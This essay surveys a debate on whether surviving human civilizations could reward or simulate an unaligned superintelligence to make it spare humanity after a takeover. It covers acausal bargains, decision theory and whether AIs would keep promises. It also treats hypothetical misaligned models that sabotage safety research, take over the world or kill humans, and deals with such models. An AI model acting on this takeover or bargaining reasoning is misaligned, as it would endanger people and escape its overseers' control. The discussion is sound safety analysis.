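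A young AI might learn enough about the humans without a detailed model of a distant civilization. It has billions of humans to study, and the survivors began as people much like them. But it can't observe what such people become after a million years of success, when their willingness to honor the bargain is most in doubt.

The survivors might also reward the AI out of sympathy or principle, without considering whether the reward made any difference. The AI would then only have to guess correctly whether they would reward it. A promise is one way to give them such a motive.

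### A promise made in advance

Greenblatt thought that a binding commitment from humanity could work if well specified. Survivors bound by it would hand over the planets even if they could gain by keeping them. The AI would only need to know what humans had promised and whether they keep promises of this kind, which should be easier than predicting the choices of a civilization far more advanced than itself.

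He added that our own promise wouldn't be enough to save us. If an AI kills us, we will never pay anybody, so any payment that could have protected us must come from aliens or other branches that made similar promises. Branches that split from ours after the promise was published in 2024 have that promise in their history too. But if Soares is right that the outcome was already close to settled by then, very few of those branches will turn out differently from ours. If we fail, most of the survivors will therefore come from histories in which nobody wrote that particular promise.

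Matolcsi uses the promise as evidence about these other civilizations. He expects a young AI to ask who would simulate Earth on the brink of superintelligence, and to think of humanity's successful descendants very early. Those descendants would have at least as much reason to run the simulation as an unaligned AI would. If the AI then finds his post, it learns that some humans want to carry out the plan. Matolcsi considers this reasonably strong evidence that civilizations like ours make such commitments while still unsure whether they will succeed.

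Another participant, TsviBT, applied this reasoning to crows. If simulators can influence an AI in this way, humans should already be treating crows well, in case the descendants of crows rule some other world and would reward us for it. Shlegeris at first thought we could leave the question until we were able to build simulations ourselves. But the bargain requires an AI to act before it can build them, and he conceded that the AI's position was more like ours than he had suggested. Matolcsi answered that no crow 50 million years ago feared losing a war with the primates or resolved to reward merciful primates if the crows won. Humans today, he said, are afraid of AI, and some of them may live to control the resources.

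The AI also has to know what the survivors would count as sparing humans. Soares argued that even if an AI agreed to give us things, we wouldn't know how to specify what we really want. Matolcsi thinks this matters much less here. The AI already had to predict which actions humans would approve of during training. Doing the same for simulators it has never met is harder, but the terms of his test are fairly concrete. For anything beyond them, he would largely defer to what people in 2024 would have approved of.

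Greenblatt doubted that most people would gain much by committing in advance. If you care about people in other universes as much as those in your own, you can pay when the time comes. If you follow CDT, you have no interest in influencing what aliens promise, and if you follow UDT, you will act as though you had already made any promise worth making. The exception is people who follow EDT and care mainly about their own universe. Before they know whether they will survive, promising to pay is good news for them because it suggests that others are promising to rescue them. Once they have survived, paying no longer gives them this good news, so they have to commit beforehand. Greenblatt still thought it useful for humans to state what they would probably pay for, because this makes them easier for the AI to predict.

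### Whether the promise would bind anyone

Shlegeris advised people to commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrives, and to carry out the plan if it still seems good. He finds acausal trade potentially very frightening and sees no need for stronger commitments. Dai went further and said that we can't commit to the plan, because nothing we do today would bind our future selves. In either case, Dai argued, the proposal is much weaker, since nobody knows whether the survivors will choose to carry out the plan.

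Matolcsi explained, under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, why he wanted a firmer commitment than Shlegeris's version. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets to prevent it seems an obviously good deal. A million years after a happy outcome, he and his friends will be safe, and he may have become a total utilitarian who thinks giving up ten planets is a waste. If he had promised only to think about it, he might reason his way out of giving them up. He described his commitment as his current self yelling at his future self to bail the others out anyway.

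Dai asked why the future self should listen. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever got rich, but as an adult he would ignore the vow. Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't literally bind himself, but thought the example helped his case, because an adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to spend only one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures.

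Dai gave two reasons to doubt this. First, an adult might keep the promise because he suspected that he owed something to the child, but people in the far future probably won't think that way. Second, the size of the sum is misleading. Money is worth less to us as we get more of it, so a hundred-millionth of a fortune hardly matters. But a utilitarian who can turn every star into good lives doesn't run out of uses for stars, and a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 400 trillion of them.

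Decision theory may not give the survivors a reason to keep the promise either. DiGiovanni asked how Dai's doubts fitted with his support for UDT, under which people should stick to such policies. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorses UDT, and that if his future self follows it, it will be because it seems right to him then, not because of an earlier vow. The two discussed a familiar case in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveler only if she predicts that he will pay her from a cash machine in town. Once he reaches the machine, he would be better off keeping his money. Survivors would likewise be better off breaking their promise, and they have had far longer to reconsider it.

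Dai's argument gives good reason to expect that most survivors won't give up resources, but the bargain needs only a few who will. DiGiovanni and Dai's traveler is one person, while there may be billions of survivors. If everyone now alive had an equal share of the universe, 800 people could provide the most that Matolcsi and Greenblatt would offer for the delay. Soares guessed that people would rather use the resources in their own universe, because one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that a future wouldn't sound very glorious if not even a tiny faction disagreed, or if the others forbade that faction to act.

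He softened his promise after the discussion. The new promise is that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He will then argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, unless someone has found a serious new objection. He invited others to post similarly vague promises.

### How sure the AI has to be

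Let *b* be the AI's credence that the survivors would carry out the plan at all. The condition for sparing its humans then becomes

*bwR*(*t* − *f*) > *c*.

Suppose again that the AI gives up one planet and that *w* is 1. If the reward is ten planets and the survivors judge well enough that *t* exceeds *f* by 0.5, then *b* must exceed 0.2. The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the reward and the quality of the survivors' judgment.

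| Reward in planets | *b* must exceed, if *t* − *f* is 1 | If *t* − *f* is 0.5 | If *t* − *f* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 (impossible) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Turchin replied to Dai that a young AI won't know whether the survivors will honor the commitment either, so it will put the chance at 0.5 and still want the deal. With a reward of ten planets and a gap of 0.5, it would expect 2.5 planets for the one it gave up. But on Turchin's guess of a 10 percent success rate for alignment, *w* is only about 1/9. The AI would then expect less than a third of a planet, and the survivors would have to offer more than 36 planets.

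Not knowing whether someone will deliver a promised reward is also a poor reason to put the chance at exactly one half. The AI will have read Dai's objections as well as Matolcsi's promise, and it might estimate the chance at 5 percent. The survivors could make up for that by offering a larger reward, as long as the AI's estimate didn't fall further as the offer grew.

The AI might also wonder whether its simulators want something else. Lucius Bushnaq suggested that an unaligned AI that had won could run so many simulations of young AIs, each using few resources, that its younger self would have felt safe ignoring the humans. Greenblatt thought it would be rather insane for an AI that cares about resources to be swayed by the number of simulations. Matolcsi added that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs in them. Some humans would give several planets to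 save one Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't, so he expects rivals to have trouble offering more than those humans.

### Deals with AI systems that already exist

Since 2025, several writers have examined more direct deals, in which humans bargain with a misaligned model before it can take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical model in 2028 that is too weak to seize power but able to sabotage safety research. Its developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model reveals that it is misaligned and stops the sabotage. Most of the money stays in escrow until humans have better tools for checking whether the model kept its side of the deal.

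The AI may also doubt that humans would keep their word. Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, considers an offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50 percent chance that humans would follow through, and the AI halves this because it can't fully trust what it sees, then *b* is 0.25 and the offer is worth an eighth of the total. Finnveden estimates that this might prevent a takeover attempt that had a 10 percent chance of success. Redwood Research notes that humans can offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but that a very large offer may be harder to believe.

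The advantage of a direct deal is that the two sides can interact. Developers can phrase the same offer to a model in many ways to see whether its answers are consistent, and can show it emails and recordings of people arranging the payment. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only have to "act like they're able to make deals", which developers can test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that "all of future humanity" can't be a party to these deals because it doesn't exist yet, and that an early AI may not be persuaded by an offer from someone it can't negotiate with. It favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon. An AI that has taken over can't do any of this with survivors in another world.

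In one respect, though, an existing model is worse off than an AI that has taken over its world. The model's developers control nearly everything it sees, and they could wipe its memory and run the negotiation again, whereas the AI that had taken over could search the records for itself. This gives humans a reason to keep even small promises to the models they have now, as Redwood Research recommends. It also gives companies a reason not to make long-term promises they have no power to guarantee, which one commenter on Finnveden's notes feared they would do. A later AI would learn more about human reliability from a history of payments to AIs than from a promise that nobody has yet had to keep. That history would still be weaker evidence about the survivors, because a developer that pays a model may want its help again later.

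## Whether a superintelligence would keep a deal made with its whole class

Even an AI that trusts the survivors to reward it might kill the humans in its world if it expects the reward to depend mostly on what other AIs do. This could happen if the survivors sample a range of AIs and reward the range as a whole. An AI that accepts the bargain must also keep it as it becomes far more intelligent, when nobody can punish it for stopping.

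### Paying each AI or paying the class

Under Matolcsi's terms, the survivors give each sampled AI ten planets if it spares its humans and a server if it kills them, regardless of what other AIs do. Survivors who couldn't test AIs one at a time might use a cruder scheme, in which they estimate what share of all possible AIs spare their humans and reward every AI in proportion to that share, perhaps by devoting some stars to a mixture of the AIs' goals.

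Rewarding the whole class encourages free riding. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely AIs, and each can expect ten planets multiplied by the share of the 1,000 that spare their humans. If they all do, each gets ten planets for the one it gives up. But an AI that kills its humans while the other 999 spare theirs gets 9.99 planets and gives up nothing. Sparing them would add only 0.01 of a planet to its reward and require it to give up a whole one, so it does better to kill them whatever the others do. If every AI reasons like this, none spares its humans and the survivors give nothing.

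An AI would spare its humans only if it believed its choice determined what more than 10 percent of the class did. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 AIs reason so similarly that they are bound to choose alike. If they spare their humans, everyone's reward rises by 1.5 planets, which is more than the one planet each of them gives up, even if the other 850 take the reward and give up nothing. A group of 80 would raise the reward by only 0.8 of a planet, so it would refuse. Paying the whole class therefore works only if the choices of AIs with different goals are strongly correlated, and how strong such correlations are is as unclear here as in Oesterheld's argument.

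The number of types of AI cancels out when the survivors reward each AI for its own choice, but not when they reward the class as a whole. An AI whose choice determines only its own action would then need a reward of more than 1,000 planets in a class of 1,000, and more than 2¹⁰⁰ planets in a class of 2¹⁰⁰. Rewarding the class only if every member spared its humans would not help. Each AI's choice could then decide the whole reward, but a single refusal would cancel the reward for every member. If each AI is 99 percent likely to spare its humans, the chance that 999 of them all do so is about one in 23,000, and the last AI would be giving up a planet for an expected 0.0004 of one.

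So the survivors should reward individual choices, which sampling allows them to do. This also addresses Soares's warning, in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that an AI might toss quantum coins and spare humans in only a tiny fraction of branches. If the survivors give ten planets for each one spared, an AI that spares its humans half the time saves half a planet on average but loses five, compared with always sparing them.

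Even with individual payment, the survivors pay a sampled paperclip maximizer, while a real one controls the humans they want to save. The real AI has a reason to spare those humans only if it thinks it might be the sampled AI, or if it treats its choice as linked to the sampled AI's. Whether it does depends on its decision theory.

### Which AIs would spare their humans

The table assumes that the reward is large enough and that the AI wants as much as possible of something, wherever it is.

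| Decision theory | The AI may be in a simulation | It knows it isn't, but survivors exist elsewhere | It knows it isn't, and no other world exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Spares them | Kills them | Kills them |
| EDT | Spares them | Spares them if its choice is good evidence of what the sampled AI chooses | Kills them |
| UDT | Spares them | Spares them | Spares them if humans had a good enough chance beforehand |

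The survivors can influence a CDT agent only by keeping it unsure whether its world is real, which is the main use of the simulations. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), lists simulations as a way to trade with AIs that are naive about decision theory. Soares thought this relied too much on luck. He argued that an AI that cares about the outside world shouldn't mind how many copies of it exist, and that hoping for one that is irrational in just the right way is no better than hoping for an aligned one.

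Matolcsi thought the first AI to take over might well be like this, because he considers CDT very common among humans. Oliver Habryka disagreed, pointing out that people often refuse to give in to threats even when giving in would leave them better off. A CDT agent with ordinary selfish goals wouldn't do that in a one-off encounter.

But an agent can behave this way without an unusual decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives two examples. A CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would stay silent in a prisoner's dilemma. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would give it CDT and make it care about others. Training could similarly produce an AI that cooperates well with its makers and colleagues but has no inclination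 to bargain with other worlds.

Some AIs might not care about their goals in other worlds at all. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes reward-seekers that want only the reward for their current actions, so two instances of the same model generally have no goal in common. A real AI of this kind would place no value on ten planets given to a sampled one, whatever its decision theory. The deal could influence it only if it believed that the survivors might control its own reward. In a February 2026 post, Alex Mallen discussed whether reward-seekers will respond to distant incentives.

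### Paying after the coin has landed

The last column of the table describes an AI that keeps its side of the deal although nobody anywhere will ever give it anything in return. The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows why a UDT agent might do this. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects you would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for your $100.

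Once the coin has landed tails, paying the $100 gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. CDT and EDT agents keep their money, while a UDT agent pays. If only one world exists, an AI that has taken it over is like someone who has seen the coin land tails. Heads would have been a world where humans succeeded, drew this AI from the distribution and gave it ten planets.

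Schwarz finds this way of reasoning insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, because people who are known to refuse rarely meet blackmailers. Schwarz replies that this person has already met one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that such agents do better, because that depends on what we compare. They meet fewer blackmailers over a lifetime, but anyone facing one does better by paying the dollar.

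Dai raised a related puzzle about agents that care only about the real world and are sure there is only one. Such an agent's later self knows more about which world is real, so it seems strange that the earlier self would want to overrule it. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives, just as a stranded traveler's incentives change after getting a ride into town. This explains why the earlier self would want to bind the later one, but it gives the later self no reason to comply.

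Soares doesn't think an LDT agent needs a promise or a commitment here. When he imagines standing at the cash machine and not paying the driver, he imagines dying in the desert, so he pays. In his view, none of the possibilities an agent compares is labeled as the real one.

### How far back the AI should look

Even an AI that follows UDT has to judge its policy from some earlier point, and the choice of point can decide whether it spares humans. Suppose the chance that humans would align the AI was 20 percent before training, 5 percent halfway through, and zero by the time it took over. If the reward is ten planets for each one the AI gives up, sparing humans is worthwhile only if their chance was above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The AI would therefore spare them if it judged the policy from before its training, but not if it judged from halfway through.

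No principle determines how far back an agent should go. Paul Christiano, who worked on FairBot with Barasz, has wondered how far back he himself should go. He could go back to 2011, when he was starting to think about such arguments, to his first coherent view of the world, or to a state where he didn't know what he valued or even how to do arithmetic. An AI that went back too far couldn't bargain for paperclips, because it wouldn't yet know that it wanted them.

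Greenblatt and Soares argued about this under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, though their question was whether civilizations would insure one another. Greenblatt imagined three planets, each with a 50 percent chance of losing to an AI, whose inhabitants would all give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They would agree that any planet that wins should give resources to the AIs on the losing planets in exchange for sparing the inhabitants. If the three outcomes are independent, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one planet wins and can do this.

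Soares replied that the more competent civilizations could work out that they were likely to win and would then stay out of the pool. Similarly, people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor. The smoker may argue that the others would have wanted to join before checking their own throats, but they can answer that they don't smoke.

Greenblatt thought this was just counterfactual mugging with something else in place of the coin toss. Suppose the predictor uses the twentieth digit of pi. You could look the digit up and refuse if it was unfavorable, but before looking, you would have wanted to make the deal. He thought updateless decision theory (UDT) solved exactly this problem.

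Soares thought that whether a superintelligence would keep the deal depended on which fact it had to ignore. In his view, the predictor is offering the agent a reward for making a decision that doesn't depend on that fact, and the agent should accept if the reward is worth more than using the fact. An agent loses little by ignoring a distant digit of pi. But if the fact is closely tied to how well the agent reasons, it should be as suspicious as a person would be of a contract that became void if they read the small print.

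James Faville answered that a superintelligence could set aside the fact in question, which is how competent its makers were, without damaging its own reasoning. He was talking about the aligned AI that would act for humanity, but an unaligned AI is in much the same position. To keep the bargain, it has to decide as it would if it didn't know that its humans had lost. By Soares's own test, this is worthwhile if humans had a good enough chance of winning beforehand.

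Ignoring the fact is harder to justify if alignment was so hard that no civilization like ours could have managed it. Soares takes this possibility seriously, and it would make failures highly correlated across worlds. An AI would then have to ignore a truth about computer science as well as an accident of history. Faville thinks it could do this too, by using everything it knows about how events unfolded but leaving out the logical facts that reveal what such events were bound to lead to. This is much harder than ignoring a coin toss, and it faces Schwarz's objection that we have no good account of how to reason from a mathematically false supposition.

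### Binding itself before it grows up

An AI that follows UDT could keep choosing to leave the humans alone every day for a billion years. A CDT agent would stop leaving them alone as soon as it was confident that its world was real. Matolcsi's rule that the AI must rewrite its own code while it is still young is meant for CDT agents, because after the change the AI no longer has a decision to reconsider.

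To follow the rule, the AI would have to change its goals reliably and permanently, and Matolcsi acknowledges that this basically means solving the alignment problem for itself. He would let it take as long as it needed, and he doesn't expect this to be much of a burden, since an AI should want to solve the problem anyway before it builds smarter successors. But the AI also has to finish before it becomes much more intelligent. If the problem is too hard for an AI that is only just smart enough to take over the world, the AI can't meet both requirements.

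Soares and Yudkowsky maintain that AIs won't keep their word at all. They set out their reasons in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider a deal much like the one with Soares's AI in the box, where humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe. They argue that the AI would have neither of the two motives that might make it pay:

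- **Honor.** A reputation for keeping promises helps people in the long run, but evolution had trouble producing a tendency to keep them only when it pays. It gave us a general distaste for cheating instead. Training is unlikely to hit on the same shortcut. Even in humans, honor often fails when one side is much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.
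- **Self-interest.** Once the AI is a superintelligence, humans can't punish it, so it has no practical reason to hand anything over.

They add that a young AI may be sincere and still be unable to commit its later self to a deal. Similarly, most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

All this counts heavily against deals in which humans free an AI today and hope for payment later. But Soares and Yudkowsky make an exception when the other party can tell which AIs will keep their deals. They compare the AI to a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing, paying $8,000 makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A salesman who sees that you can't judge cars will bring out a broken one, but he will sell a mechanic a working car even if he isn't honorable.

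The survivors would ask their superintelligent advisers whether the sampled AI's new code guaranteed that neither it nor its successors would ever harm the humans, rather than accept the AI's promise. They would keep their side of the deal only if it did. This is very close to what Soares and Yudkowsky say would make a deal work, which is the ability to examine a young AI and see how the resulting superintelligence would choose. They deny that present-day humans have this ability, but they don't show that a civilization with aligned superintelligent help would lack it.

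Their argument does apply to the real AI in one respect, because no adviser will inspect its code. Cheating would be too risky while it thinks it may be in a simulation, but it could still break the deal by mistake. If Anyone Builds It predicts that the features that make weaker AIs behave honorably will fail as they become superintelligent, and a rule that an AI writes into its own mind might fail in the same way. In a simulation, the survivors would notice the flaw and withhold the reward, but in the real world the humans would be safe only until the flaw took effect, perhaps thousands of years later.

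### Whether everyone could exploit such an AI

One commenter objected that anyone with a story about simulators could easily exploit an AI persuaded by Matolcsi's argument, and that others would learn to do so before it could take over a world. If this is right, the AIs that humans need to influence would not be persuaded by the argument.

Greenblatt answered that the bargain doesn't exploit the AI, since the AI gets more resources in expectation. An AI can accept a good offer from one possible simulator without obeying all of them, if it weighs each by its probability and by how much it offers. The objection is much stronger against AIs that care how many simulations of them exist, because anyone with enough computers could run some. Greenblatt expects many civilizations to compete for such an AI's resources until each has to use about as much as it gains. Humans could still trade with whoever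 ended up with the resources. Matolcsi gave some weight to the possibility that humanity's descendants would be the first simulators the AI thought of, in which case it would protect its humans before it made any worse deals.

Another commenter thought the offer was unfair because the survivors know which AIs are simulated and the AIs don't. He compared it to tossing a coin, looking at the result, and then offering someone a bet on heads at 99 to 1. It makes sense to refuse that bet, because the person offering it probably wouldn't have done so if the coin had landed heads. But the survivors publish their terms in advance and offer every AI the same ten planets for one, so the terms don't depend on which AIs they know to be simulated. Someone who offered 99 to 1 on every toss and always paid would lose money on average, so that bet would be worth taking.

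### Whether the offer is a threat

A sensible agent might ignore threats on principle, since people have no reason to threaten someone who never gives in. A 2010 reply to Nelson used this idea against his promise to shut down any simulated AI that destroyed mankind. According to the reply, a rogue AI could modify itself, before it first looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. Anyone who simulated the AI would find that it had already done this, so nobody would bother to make the threat.

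The reply works only if Nelson gives up his threat. Suppose the AI has a 99 percent chance of finishing its calculation if it destroys the Earth and a 90 percent chance if it doesn't, and that it is equally likely to be the original or the copy. If Nelson carries out his threat regardless, an AI that has blinded itself succeeds only if it is the original, so its overall chance is 49.5 percent, while an AI that listens to him has a 90 percent chance. But if blinding itself makes Nelson abandon the plan, there are no copies and its chance is 99 percent, so each side would like to commit first.

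A paperclip maximizer would gain nothing by blinding itself to Matolcsi's offer. If the survivors stopped making the offer, the AI would keep one more planet in its own world but lose ten in theirs. Soares counts a proposal as a threat if the people making it would have no reason to do so knowing the AI would refuse, and the AI would be better off if they had never made it. The survivors' offer meets the first condition, as any conditional offer does, but it doesn't meet the second for an AI that wants paperclips wherever they are.

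Soares pointed out that the offer can meet both conditions for an AI with different values. An AI might care about what each of its instances experiences, including every copy. Suppose there is one real AI of this kind, and the survivors run nine simulations of it. Its only instance would have had a universe without the simulations, but now nine of its ten instances can get ten planets at most. If the AI cares about how well its instances do on average, the simulations have made it much worse off, and Soares expects it to ignore the offer as it would any other threat.

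Matolcsi tried to avoid this. He wants every AI to profit from being brought to life, partly for moral reasons and partly so that his offers don't count as threats. So under his terms, even an AI that wants only to survive and needlessly harms its humans has up to a 25 percent chance of survival. An AI that cares about how many of its instances survive gains from this, but one that cares about the proportion that survive would have preferred the surviving humans to leave it alone. Greenblatt set these AIs aside as a messy case, but thought a deal would probably be possible with any that were happy to be simulated in return for something like a millionth of the universe.

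Habryka worried instead that superintelligences would retaliate once they matured and realized that someone had fooled them when they were young. Matolcsi answered that he wasn't trying to fool them into acting against their own interests. An AI that discovered the scheme would find that it had been offered a good deal. He added that "bamboozle" in his title referred to a phrase of Soares's.

### Whether rivals could outbid humans

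Other AIs could make offers too. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch willing to turn two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turned one into staples. If that branch had more measure than the worlds where humans survived, its offer might be better than the humans' offer. Another commenter asked why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't run its own simulations and reward young AIs that changed themselves to want paperclips.

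But if two AIs both value planets in proportion to their number, any such trade that benefits one harms the other, whatever the exchange rate. The staple maximizer would give up two planets in its own world for one in the paperclip maximizer's. It gains only if the paperclip maximizer's world has more than twice the measure of its own, while the paperclip maximizer gains only if that world has less than twice the measure.

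Humans avoid this problem because some of them value one Earth far above other planets. Matolcsi expects few rivals to value anything in our world as highly, since it contains nothing they already want to protect. Two maximizers might still trade in other ways, for example by making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but those deals wouldn't require destroying the Earth.

TsviBT suggested that much older rivals might have more to offer. In his example, the crocodile's ancient relatives had a 20 percent chance of giving rise to a civilization that aligned its AI, while humane survivors control only 0.01 percent of worlds. An AI that noticed this would try to find out what the crocodiles' heirs wanted. They would have 2,000 times as much to offer as humans, but this would matter only if the AI couldn't give them what they wanted while leaving its humans alone. According to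 Redwood Research's notes on takeover, it is unclear why anyone would bargain to have a powerless group of people killed, though someone might do so as part of a threat.

Soares thought the most likely buyers were aliens in the AI's own universe, who might want copies of human minds for reasons of their own. The AI could supply these after killing everyone. Greenblatt noted that copies of a mind take almost no resources to make, so the AI could sell them without giving up any other deal. But it would lose the survivors' reward if it killed the originals, so the survivors' offer would still give it a reason to keep the originals alive.

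Lucius Bushnaq, who had raised the possibility of a contest between human and AI simulators, doubted that simulations would change much. If Alice and Bob are about to fight over a pie, and Bob has only a small chance *p* of winning, they may settle by giving Bob a share of about *p*. Bob can't improve his share by threatening to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Bushnaq wasn't sure humanity's share would be enough for more than a year of survival. Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep the AI from killing people, so *p* could be very small.

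### Whether so small a reason would be enough

An AI might have a good reason to spare its humans and still not act on it. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a tangible planet for simulators it has never seen. He suspects that an AI with this attitude wouldn't be able to take over, but he acknowledges that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take an argument about simulations seriously.

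Redwood Research's notes raise the more ordinary possibility that an AI would neglect to keep people alive. Greenblatt estimates there that doing so would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very slight motive could be enough. But human organizations almost never get around to small, unimportant tasks unrelated to their main work, and an AI could be the same. It might also be too impatient to accept even a month's delay.

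Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that takes over will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive won't be enough. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and is enough. That figure covers other motives besides the bargain, since some AIs might care a little about humans for humans' own sake and others might expect to trade with aliens they meet. It excludes deaths during the takeover itself.

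Estimates for the bargain by itself vary widely. Faville guessed that if humans had no easier way to survive a misaligned AI, there was a 30 percent chance that some kind of insurance trade would save them to a substantial extent. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes estimated about a 1 percent chance that trade with surviving human branches would give an AI a reason to spare us. The commenter mainly doubted that the survivors would have much to offer, because they would be so rare.
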